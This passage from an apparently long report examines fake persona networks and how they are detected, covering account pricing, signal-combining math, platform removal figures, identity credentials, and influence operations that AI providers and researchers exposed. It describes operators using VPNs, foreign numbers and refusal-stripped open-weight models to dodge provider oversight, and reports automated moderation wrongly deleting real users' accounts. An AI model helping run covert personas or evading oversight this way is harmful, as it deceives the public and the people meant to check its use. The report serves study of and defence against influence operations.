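Prices also vary by platform. The global average is about $0.10 for X and Instagram but $1.02 for WhatsApp, where other users can see the phone number and an operator may need one from the right country. WhatsApp prices rose by an average of 15% in the month before national elections, and Telegram prices by 12%. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

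Failed verifications can raise the cost of 1,000 working accounts. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the gap arises because many platforms now block the virtual numbers sold in bulk to businesses. If buyers had to pay for failures, a 21% success rate would raise the US price of 1,000 accounts from $260 to about $1,240.

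At the rate X removed accounts in the NATO experiment, an operator would have to open about 5,600 to have 1,000 left after five weeks. Verifying them at ten cents each would cost about $560. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, called such costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post. But if a platform removes Carol after five months, her operator can't buy back her history, because a new Carol would have no old posts and no neighbours who remember her.

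Language models lower the cost of writing, translating and inventing life stories. That work used to be a large expense. The Internet Research Agency, for example, had about 80 people working on its American operation. Models don't make SIM cards, phones or internet connections cheaper, and they don't make accounts age faster. Agents can open accounts, as in the campaigns The Indian Express described, but each account still needs a phone number that can receive the verification code. The remaining costs are mostly small, so phone numbers and devices are probably more useful to defenders as evidence than as a financial barrier.

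Payments leave evidence too, though mostly about the sellers. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined the ten cryptocurrency payments that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had made. It could reliably trace only four, because the other six went through wallets that pool many customers' money. One provider, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at a single address in 26 months.

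### Combining weak signals

An unexpected connection or a shared device proves little, but several weak signals together can be convincing. The likelihood ratio measures how much each one should count:

likelihood ratio = share of fake accounts with the signal ÷ share of genuine accounts with it

If the signals are independent, an investigator can multiply their ratios:

new odds = old odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

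Suppose, as an invented example, that one account in 1,000 is fake. The odds that a randomly chosen account is fake are then 1 to 999.

| Signal | Fake accounts with it | Genuine accounts with it | Likelihood ratio | Odds of being fake so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Connects from an unexpected country | 40% | 2% | 20 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Shares a device with several accounts | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.6 to 1 | 38% |
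| Keeps hours that don't fit its time zone | 50% | 1% | 50 | 30 to 1 | 97% |

An account with only the first signal is still 98% likely to be genuine, but one with all three is probably fake. Requiring all three signals gives low recall, however, because only 6% of the fake accounts (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) have them all. Among a million accounts, the rule would find 60 of the 1,000 fakes and wrongly flag about two genuine users.

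Those odds of 30 to 1 depend heavily on the three signals being independent. A real nurse from Leeds who takes a job in Dubai might connect from an unexpected country, share a computer with her housemates and post at strange hours for Leeds, all because she moved. If one genuine account in 10,000 shows all three signals for such reasons, the rule wrongly flags about 100 people instead of two, and the odds fall to 0.6 to 1, no better than after two independent signals. If the second and third signals only repeated the first, the odds would stay at 1 to 50.

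Dependence between signals can also make the evidence stronger. If the same fake accounts tend to show all three signals because one operator runs them in the same way, the rule will catch more than 6% of fakes. A platform therefore needs to measure how often the whole combination occurs among fake and genuine accounts instead of multiplying separate ratios. This is difficult for rare combinations, because measuring a rate of two in a million among genuine accounts would require millions of accounts already known to be genuine.

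### What removal totals leave out

Meta told a UK parliamentary committee that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. Recent quarterly totals have ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion.

The 99.9% is the share of the accounts Meta acted on that it found itself. It isn't recall, because it leaves out any persona that neither the software nor a user noticed. If Meta had caught only 1,000 fakes and found 999 of them itself, the figure would be the same.

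The total also includes personal profiles that people made for a business or a pet, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, but excludes the millions of sign-ups that Meta says it blocks each day. Meta often catches fake accounts within minutes of their creation, before anyone could build a persona.

The share of accounts that are fake can rise even when a platform removes more of them. Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, yet its estimate of fakes as a share of Facebook's daily active people rose from 4% to 5%. Operators may have opened more fake accounts.

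In October 2026, Meta announced that it had removed more than 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups used by scam networks in West Africa. *Nigeria, Ghana in spotlight as Meta removes 3.7m accounts in scam crackdown* (Umeh, 2026) reports that most targeted people in the United States and Britain through profiles impersonating Americans and Britons. The operation involved police from ten countries and 15 technology companies. It led to 28 arrests and the rescue of 117 people in Ghana whom the scammers had allegedly forced to work for them. The total doesn't show how many of the 3.7 million were personas or how many people ran them.

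A similar total from September covers about 3.7 million more accounts, pages and other items that Meta acted against using information from the Singapore police. *Milioane de conturi și pagini legate de escrocherii online* (Ion, 2026) reports that more than 3.6 million of those actions came in July, mostly against empty, inactive pages that scammers could buy or activate later. Removing them may have prevented fraud, but the total is weak evidence of how well Meta detects fabricated personas, because empty pages have no life story to keep consistent.

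Meta has since reported removing more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts from Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire in three months, according to Nairametrics' *Meta removes 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in Nigeria, Côte d’Ivoire* (2026). Sextortion means getting intimate images from someone and threatening to publish them. Meta told the UK committee about only six networks of coordinated inauthentic behaviour that it had disrupted in the first half of 2026. These networks are much closer to Carol and Dev, and the billions of other removals are almost no guide to how many such networks Meta misses.

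### Real people who lose their accounts

*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the cases of Camille Hanson and Athenia Rodney. Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, Meta told her that she couldn't request another review. Rodney runs a group called JuneteenthNY. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and complained to a US regulator, but recovered the accounts only after The New York Times intervened.

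Meta said in March that it would give AI a larger role in enforcement. According to HuffPost Greece, employees later told The Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and that automated systems often removed legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

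Meta answers that its new AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. A spokesman added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times asked about, so those cases aren't evidence against the new systems. But the percentages come from Meta's internal tests, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified them. AI could also have a lower error rate and still make more errors in total if it handles more cases. If it makes 87 mistakes on a set of cases where people would make 100, it would make 174 on twice as many cases.

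Meta also publishes two error measures, one as a share of all content posted and the other as a share of enforcement actions. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content. *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Neither figure is specific to fake accounts. Applying a 9% error rate to 1.1 billion removals would give about 99 million wrongful ones, which is probably far too high because so many fake accounts are obvious.

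Independent counts are no more precise. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 of them were on Meta's platforms, up from 210 in all of 2025, though other reports attribute all 657 to Meta. The count includes only cases the group documented, and some of the platforms' decisions may have been correct.

Meta says humans still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but users complain that no person answers. In June 2026, its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, recommended clearer explanations and human review of difficult cases.

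### Identity checks and personhood credentials

A platform could avoid some of this guesswork by asking every user for identification. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia partly to photo ID rules and partly to the cost of SIM cards. In the NATO experiment, VKontakte had both the most expensive fake accounts, at about 72 euro cents each, and the highest removal rate. The researchers suggest this could be part of a wider tightening of digital control, although their experiment can't establish the cause. X removed 82% of its fake accounts even though they cost only about one cent each, so a platform can catch fakes even when accounts are cheap.

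National rules are easy to avoid when an account can operate across borders. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain has passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply many verifications. The Cambridge index could help show whether the law raises prices.

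Identity checks also create a record of who is behind each account, which may be dangerous for someone criticising a government under a false name. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to reduce that danger in *Personhood credentials*. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person and give them one digital credential. They could then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing who they are.

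The scheme has two main requirements. An issuer must give each person only one credential, and nobody should be able to use the credential to link that person's activity on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites share their records. A person would have a different pseudonym on each site. If a site allowed one account per credential, an operator with a single credential could run Carol or Dev there, but not both.

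A network of 100 personas would then need credentials from about 100 people, which would probably cost far more than 100 text messages. But some people might sell or lend theirs, and a criminal group that can force people to work in a scam centre could presumably take their credentials too. The limit would also be looser if several issuers each gave the same person a credential. A credential shows only that a person exists, so a 30-year-old man could use his own to pose as Carol and have a language model write every post.

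The best-known attempt to deploy something similar is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that they haven't already registered. It expanded to the United States in 2025, but authorities elsewhere have objected to how it collects biometric data. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred payments for iris scans because money could distort people's consent, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected from people there. Even if the cryptography hides people's identities from websites, people still have to trust whoever performs the scan.

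Adler and colleagues acknowledge that credentials could exclude people and give issuers too much power. People without documents, a suitable phone or a nearby office might not be able to get one. In the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts, 10,000 of them fake, a requirement that shut out 2% of genuine users would exclude 19,800 people, nearly twice the number of fakes. Optional credentials would avoid that, but the accounts without one would then include both personas like Carol and real people who couldn't get a credential or didn't want one.

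## Persona networks exposed by the companies whose models they used

Carol's operator might pass every identity check, but if he uses a chatbot to write her posts, the company that runs the chatbot can read all his requests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have banned many such operators and published reports on some of them.

### What a model provider can see

If the operator pastes Carol's and Dev's biographies into the chatbot and asks for a reply from each, the provider has both personas in one request. Their followers could connect the two only through a leak or a shared habit. The provider may also have the drafts he rejected, the language he writes instructions in, and his weekly report to whoever is paying him. If a draft later appears word for word under Carol's name, the provider can connect a customer to her account without analysing anyone's style.

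A provider may also see people planning an operation, while a platform usually notices it once its posts are circulating, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic cannot track a text after the operator copies it out of Claude, so it used public posts, data from other companies and outside research to find out what happened next.

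Operators also try to hide from providers, with mixed success. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the people behind three Iranian accounts used VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly mentioned their locations, employers and jobs in conversation. Anthropic checked these details against public sources and connected each account to a state propaganda institution.

An operator who runs an open-weight model avoids this kind of exposure because the model's developer never receives the requests, and so has no drafts to search or account to close.

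Switching between companies also limits how much of an operation each company sees. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a network Anthropic exposed that year was linked to the same actor as "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The actor apparently kept operating after losing its ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI made the connection only after reading Anthropic's report.

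### Instructions that describe the network

In 2025, Anthropic exposed a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas. The service kept a structured record for each persona and used a model to choose when each should act. An operator who uses a model this way has to keep sending it details about the personas and what is happening around them. The provider therefore receives something close to a full list of the personas, which an outside investigator would have to compile by connecting accounts one at a time.

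Files that keep a model consistent between sessions can also serve as evidence. In one of the 2026 cases, a user ran Claude as a persona named "Deadshot" and gave it the same standing instructions in hundreds of sessions. The instructions described a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the intended readers of the work. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence. The user also managed about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts. An internal report called their apparent independence the network's "greatest strategic asset".

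Requests for software can expose a network even if the provider never sees its posts. Anthropic says that BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to an election-manipulation platform built with Claude. The platform profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies and managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboard recorded millions for a senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify that figure. It also found no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities.

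Another operation, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile, used a real person's identity. The operator copied an activist's Telegram account, had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that an AI was involved, but it saw only the conversations and would have missed any doubts they kept to themselves. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, imitations of informal writing often failed to pass a classifier, but people have much less reason to be suspicious of a message that appears under a familiar name.

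### Posts that match a prompt

The simplest match occurs when several accounts publish the results of one request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation called "Fish Food" in which seven posts from a single prompt appeared on six accounts. The prompt shows that the posts came from the same customer, which a model fingerprint would not show. Six real supporters could still have copied the posts from a shared list, so the match is better evidence that the posts had a common source than that one operator ran the accounts.

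That distinction matters in Kenya, where agencies commonly pay local influencers to promote a message, according to Anthropic. One user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments. Some praised the energy minister, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The user also ordered posts for shops from the same template. Anthropic began investigating suspicious activity in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on ChatGPT. The tweets never spread beyond a group of fake accounts and local influencers.

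In a larger case, Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the stories. The network took different political sides in different places, apparently depending on who was paying. Ordinary coordination analysis helped to map it. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. They also shared a hosting arrangement, and most of the fake accounts were created in June and July 2025.

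The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest.

### Operators who reported on their own work

KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review". The operation often wrote both a post and the replies to it, so that one operator's output looked like a lively discussion. Its staff also used ChatGPT to draft a performance review of how they had set up and run the operation. OpenAI found that the accounts' public behaviour closely matched the review.

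OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, covers two more groups of users who were probably in China. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised US tariffs. Operators uploaded reports on how to keep their personas credible. X had independently suspended accounts involved, which strengthens OpenAI's case because X would have seen the accounts' behaviour but not the prompts.

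A provider can also start with a few posts and uncover a much larger campaign. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with social media posts that promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute described itself as a community of experts in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

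No machine-text detector could have exposed those copied articles, because people had written the originals. Another article contained a better clue, a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". English speakers call it the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI found the site's articles because its users' promotional posts pointed to the site, although ChatGPT hadn't produced the articles themselves.

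OpenAI's records also linked Telegram channels that looked separate. One user wrote posts for a German channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), while a second, who also promoted the institute, made logos for that channel and about 11 others aimed at readers in five countries. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but the posts about the institute usually got few views. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI couldn't establish how they were connected to the users in Russia.

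### Seven journalists who didn't exist

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published a report on two operations, one of which it called "Bogus Bylines". Users in Iran had invented seven journalists: Ervin B. Hoskins, Noah Lamington, Sophia Gonzalez, Michael Harrison, Ericka Feusier, Jenny Williams and Alice Johnson. The users presented them as Western writers, mostly American, specialising in foreign policy and human rights, according to Acento's *OpenAI detecta red de periodistas falsos* (2026). Some of the personas had profiles on sites such as X, Instagram and Medium.

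The users generally wrote to ChatGPT in Persian. They had it polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, adapt them to particular outlets and draft emails to editors. OpenAI then searched the web and found almost 100 articles published under the seven names in about a dozen outlets. The first appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

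That averages about one article per persona per month, and the average for original articles is lower because the total includes syndicated copies. Carol sends 40 messages a week to people who may remember what she said. A freelance journalist can deal with an editor through a short email and a finished article, so these personas had far fewer chances to contradict themselves. They lasted 15 months, but this is weak evidence that a model could keep up daily conversation for that long.

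Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026), a translated Washington Post report, describes how one newspaper came to publish one of the articles. The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, ran a column by Hoskins on the cost of the war to Americans. It came from PeaceVoice, a progressive group in Oregon that had sent the paper columns for years. The editor, David Adlerstein, seldom used them because his readers are mostly Republican, but he found this one thoughtful. He trusted PeaceVoice and didn't check who Hoskins was.

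Tom Hastings, who runs PeaceVoice, had also thought the column was authentic. The persona was convincing partly because his views were ordinary. Hastings saw legitimate criticism of the war and nothing especially favourable to Iran. The column prompted a letter to the editor, which Adlerstein said was unusual for an opinion piece on a national subject.

Hoskins's photograph and social media accounts also held clues. OpenAI's image-checking tool indicated that the photograph came from the company's own software. X showed that his account connected through a "West Asia" Android app, and Instagram placed his account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). An editor who saw those locations would have had good reason to ask about them, though travel could have explained them. Both accounts appeared to be suspended by the time of the newspaper's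 report. Hastings says he will insist on a Zoom meeting if Hoskins submits anything else.

The articles reached more people than the operation's social media comments did. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one outlet that carried them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Follower counts don't show how many people read an article, however. The comments usually drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators' internal reports used a misleading calculation, possibly to make those results look better.

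Not every published piece had to get past an editor. The Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles under four of the names, but Hoskins's posts on Daily Kos appeared in a community section where anyone can publish without prior review, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The posts were still online when KJZZ checked, but Infobae later reported that Daily Kos had removed them. Infobae counts at least 20 outlets, while the figure in other reports is about a dozen.

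Daily Kos's founder, Markos Moulitsas, worried about the effect on genuine members, some of whom already accuse people they disagree with of being bots. He said the campaign would make that worse.

OpenAI established that the seven journalists were fabricated and that the same operation ran them all, but it couldn't name the operator. The activity resembled a company's campaign for a client.

### A think tank with real employees

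The other operation in the October report, "Dark Clark", was Russian and took its name from an invented woman, Mia Clark. She supposedly ran the Social Research Center, a think tank that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Its Latin American employees were real people who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they were working for a Russian operation.

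The evidence for Russian control came from reports that users had ChatGPT write. The reports discussed pay, hiring and dismissals, and OpenAI concluded from them that the users controlled the centre, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian account of NBC News's reporting. The operation used ChatGPT mostly for reports to superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had wanted a shortcut and that it helped to get them caught.

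Hiring people solves most of a persona network's problems. The employees had their own memories, writing styles and working hours, so stylometry and timing analysis would not have flagged them. Only their boss needed a made-up biography. But employees can talk to journalists, compare notes or wonder who pays them, and hiring them costs more than giving a model another biography.

The same users made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May, a water company official appeared to say that the government was about to cut off La Paz's supply. The Bolivian government denied it. In another recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

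The operators' activity involving schools in Peru drew the widest reaction. They claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

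OpenAI therefore gave the operation the highest impact rating of any it had disrupted. The rating depends partly on the operators' own claims, which are unreliable. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of them, and it found that the operators had asked ChatGPT to look for incidents they could take credit for. There is outside evidence for the event in Peru, but the operators' role in it is less certain.

Their identity is also uncertain. They asked ChatGPT about Politology, a Russian influence organisation descended from the Wagner Group's operations, much more often than about any other Russian organisation. That suggests a connection, though OpenAI didn't attribute the campaign to Politology. Anthropic separately linked the same organisation to a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who used Claude to help run a radio station's daily propaganda. Anthropic's investigation started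 with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

OpenAI was struck by how closely both October operations resembled complex influence operations from before AI, with models making some of the work easier.

### How the cases compare

The companies rate reach on the six-level Breakout Scale. Level 1 is for material confined to one community on one platform, and higher levels mean the material spread further. The scale doesn't measure whether the material persuaded anyone. Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

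| Case | Personas or accounts | Period | Reach | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service, 2025 | Over 100 personas | – | – | Persona records and requests to decide when each should act |
| Fish Food | 6 accounts | – | – | Seven posts from one prompt |
| Two China-linked campaigns | – | Exposed June 2026 | – | Uploaded reports; X also suspended accounts |
| Burke Institute | About 12 Telegram channels, plus other accounts | February 2025 to August 2026 | Low 3 | ChatGPT posts that led to the website |
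| LKM Company | More than 320 X accounts | From mid-2025 | 2 | Anthropic's investigation of influence operations in the region |
| Malaysian platform | About 1,000 accounts | – | 2 | Anthropic's internal detection |
| Copied activist's account | 1 real person impersonated, plus Instagram accounts | – | 2 | Anthropic's internal investigation |
| Kenyan tweets | – | Several sessions | 1 | Tip from OpenAI |
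| UAE campaign | About 300 accounts | Hundreds of sessions | 3 | Anthropic's internal investigation |
| Bogus Bylines | 7 personas | July 2025 to October 2026 | 4 for the articles | Bylines that OpenAI matched to published articles |
| Dark Clark | 1 known persona, plus real staff | At least March to May 2026 | 5 | Reports on pay, hiring and dismissals |

The Burke Institute's period runs from the registration of its website to OpenAI's report, so the personas may have been active for less time.

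More accounts didn't bring more reach. Seven journalists reached a higher level on the scale than about 1,000 fake X accounts because they reached the audiences of existing outlets. Anthropic similarly found that the widest real audiences across its nine cases came through state radio and television. An operator needs many accounts to create the impression of a crowd, but the scale isn't designed to measure that impression.

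Small differences in the ratings mean little. Anthropic gave LKM's network a 2 because it saw no spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It gave a Bangladeshi fake-news operation a 3, even though it found no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond the channels that carried them.

### The 2026 midterm elections

OpenAI and Anthropic both set up teams to watch for misuse before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Myers (2026) reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that on 29 October OpenAI opened a monitoring centre where staff examined prompts that software had flagged. Anthropic placed analysts in San Francisco, New York and Washington.

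In mid-October, American officials worried that foreign operators might use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude against the midterms, but it wasn't clear that they were doing so, according to Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026). A week later, outside researchers attributed two fraudulent videos about a Senate candidate to a Russian operation called Storm-1516. One got about 857,000 views in 24 hours, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The researchers worked from the videos and the accounts that spread them, so they didn't need a provider's logs.

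### What the companies choose to publish

Everything known about these prompts comes from companies reporting on the misuse of their own products, and the companies decide which cases to publish and how much to say. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, so they are a poor sample of ordinary misuse. In its October report, OpenAI didn't disclose how many ChatGPT accounts it had banned or name the outlets that published the seven journalists.

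Companies can benefit from looking vigilant in these reports, and they have an interest in how readers judge the harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) said that the operations had not significantly increased their audience through OpenAI's services. That may well have been true, but outsiders couldn't inspect the accounts to check. Outsiders can sometimes check what happened in public. For example, reporters reached the editors who had published Hoskins, and All Eyes on Wagner confirmed the identities of people in the Central African case.

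Most cases also had low reach partly because of when the companies caught them. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach doesn't show how they would have done if left alone.

The published cases also overrepresent careless operators. Suppose 100 operators run persona networks, 50 using a hosted model that also writes their work reports and 50 running an open-weight model on their own machines. If providers catch 20 of the first group, readers of those 20 cases will get the impression that operators expose themselves through their work reports. Providers would have caught only 20% of all operators, and their records would contain no trace of the 50 who never used a hosted model.

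## Persona networks exposed by platforms, researchers and the people they contacted

An operator who runs an open-weight model leaves no prompts for a company to read, but the personas still have to post in public. Researchers and platforms have exposed several networks from this public activity. The US Justice Department seized two internet domains that another network had used, and an automated news site was discovered after a lawyer received an interview request that looked odd.

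### Text the model left behind

Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found an early network in 2023 by searching Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. Many accounts that had posted it belonged to people quoting the chatbot, but others led to 1,140 fabricated personas with stolen photographs. Yang and Menczer named the network fox8, after one of the websites it promoted.

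The bots in Fox8-23, a dataset that researchers later used to test bot classifiers, come from this network. Machine-text detectors of the time couldn't tell its accounts from human ones. Researchers found the network through the leftover phrase and used the accounts' coordinated behaviour to determine its extent.

In 2024, researchers at Clemson University described 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times that year, mainly in support of Donald Trump and other Republicans. The operator had switched from OpenAI's models to Dolphin, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 modified to refuse fewer requests. After the switch, OpenAI could no longer see the operator's prompts, but some of the public posts named Dolphin as the model that wrote them.

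### The same opinion in different words

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts that posed as ordinary American voters, mostly Trump supporters. Many of their posts opened with a short self-description, such as "As a conservative" or "I'm a proud Arizona Republican". The rest of the wording varied, but some adjectives recurred, such as "honest" and "transparent" in posts about the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt.

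Alethea, which sells software for finding such networks, says the varied wording made this one harder to map. Its software detected the coordination mainly from account details and posting behaviour. Most of the accounts were created in batches on the same dates, and a few shared a profile picture. The accounts posted only replies, often 5 to 15 minutes after the original post.

They also posted on X from about 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern time and almost never at weekends. If 400 people posted equally often every day, about 29% of their posts would fall at the weekend, so a weekend gap is more suspicious in a group that size than in one person.

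The personas did not keep to one opinion. About 140 of them posted about the US government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in May and June 2025. When the Justice Department said in July that it would not release a client list, some defended the decision and others attacked Trump. One account that had praised the attorney general, Pam Bondi, later criticized her and alleged a cover-up. Alethea thinks the models' posts reflected the mood online instead of a script. That is plausible, but many genuine Trump supporters were angry about the same announcement, so a change of opinion wouldn't show that any one account was fake.

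The network also posted at least one apparent error message from a model. Alethea got exactly the same message from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that the operator used Gemini, though Alethea doesn't consider the match conclusive.

Leaks like this are probably too rare to expose a persona run on its own. The network posted about 35,100 times over 90 days, an average of 390 posts a day. If only one of those posts was an error message, a persona like Carol, with 1,040 messages in six months, would have about a 3% chance of posting at least one, and a network of 100 such personas would have about a 95% chance. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single message, and Alethea may have missed others.

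X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation. Alethea couldn't identify the operator.

### Recurring faces and copied videos

People can notice a reused face without software. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts and channels where artificial presenters or deepfakes of real commentators, such as Rachel Maddow, discussed world affairs and finance. One invented presenter appeared on 154 channels. Viewers noticed the repetition and made a meme about the character.

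A shared face is limited evidence that channels share an operator. Sadek and Turner, who work for the network-analysis company Graphika, think the channels probably used the same production system, but they couldn't confirm that one operator ran them or find out where the faces came from. Several people trying to earn money from views could have used the same presenter, just as unrelated users of one model produce output with the same recognizable traits.

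It is also debatable whether all these presenters count as personas. Most of the YouTube videos had a label saying they contained altered or artificial material, so viewers had some warning. Sadek and Turner saw no such labels on the other platforms. By the time they published in July 2026, more than 200 of the YouTube channels were gone.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, has better evidence of a common source. It covers 26 channels in Russian and English that mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of a Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. Five of them used artificial newsreaders.

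Two of the channels investigated by DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, presented themselves as separate outlets but had identical thumbnails, and some videos on one still carried the other's branding. Eight channels stopped and resumed posting at the same time. On at least one channel, the video descriptions included an AI model's suggestions for further edits. DFRLab doesn't say which of these clues it noticed first.

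The total of nearly two billion views covers each channel's whole lifetime, and one channel accounts for more than a billion of them. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that somebody turned the older channels into content farms in 2025, so some of the views may belong to earlier videos.

### Seized domains

In July 2024, the US Justice Department disrupted a Russian bot farm with 968 X accounts that ran on software called Meliorator. According to the department, a deputy editor-in-chief at the Russian state broadcaster RT organised the bot farm's development in early 2022.

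In the Meliorator software, each false identity was called a "soul" and each automated action a "thought". A soul could have a name, a location, a photograph and political views, and the software filled in whatever the operator left blank. It also grouped souls with similar politics into archetypes. This is a tidy way to manage many biographies, but the published descriptions don't show that the software could retain a soul's conversations.

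The department seized two internet domains that the operators had used to create email addresses for the accounts. An email server that only the operator controls would connect Carol and Dev almost at once, even if their fluent posts never revealed that they had the same operator. What first drew investigators' attention to Meliorator is not public.

### An interview request that looked odd

In 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, received an email from a purported reporter named Michael Chen, who asked loaded questions and offered only a written exchange. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that Calvin could find no record of a Michael Chen at the publication, The Wire by Acutus, that he forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the nonprofit The Midas Project, and that a machine-text detector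 flagged it.

Johnston then looked at the site's code, which anyone could view in a browser. It included a button for generating a story draft and a system for collecting quotations by email. The site had published 94 articles since late December. A detector rated 69% of them as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly machine-written.

The code is much better evidence than the detector's percentages, since real journalists also use models to draft articles. The site's records showed that an automated reviewer checked the articles and that the site typically published each one ten seconds after its last correction. The reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but the site published them all.

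Johnston also alleges a political connection. He found that people had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and about half of those shares came from Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state regulation of AI and whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

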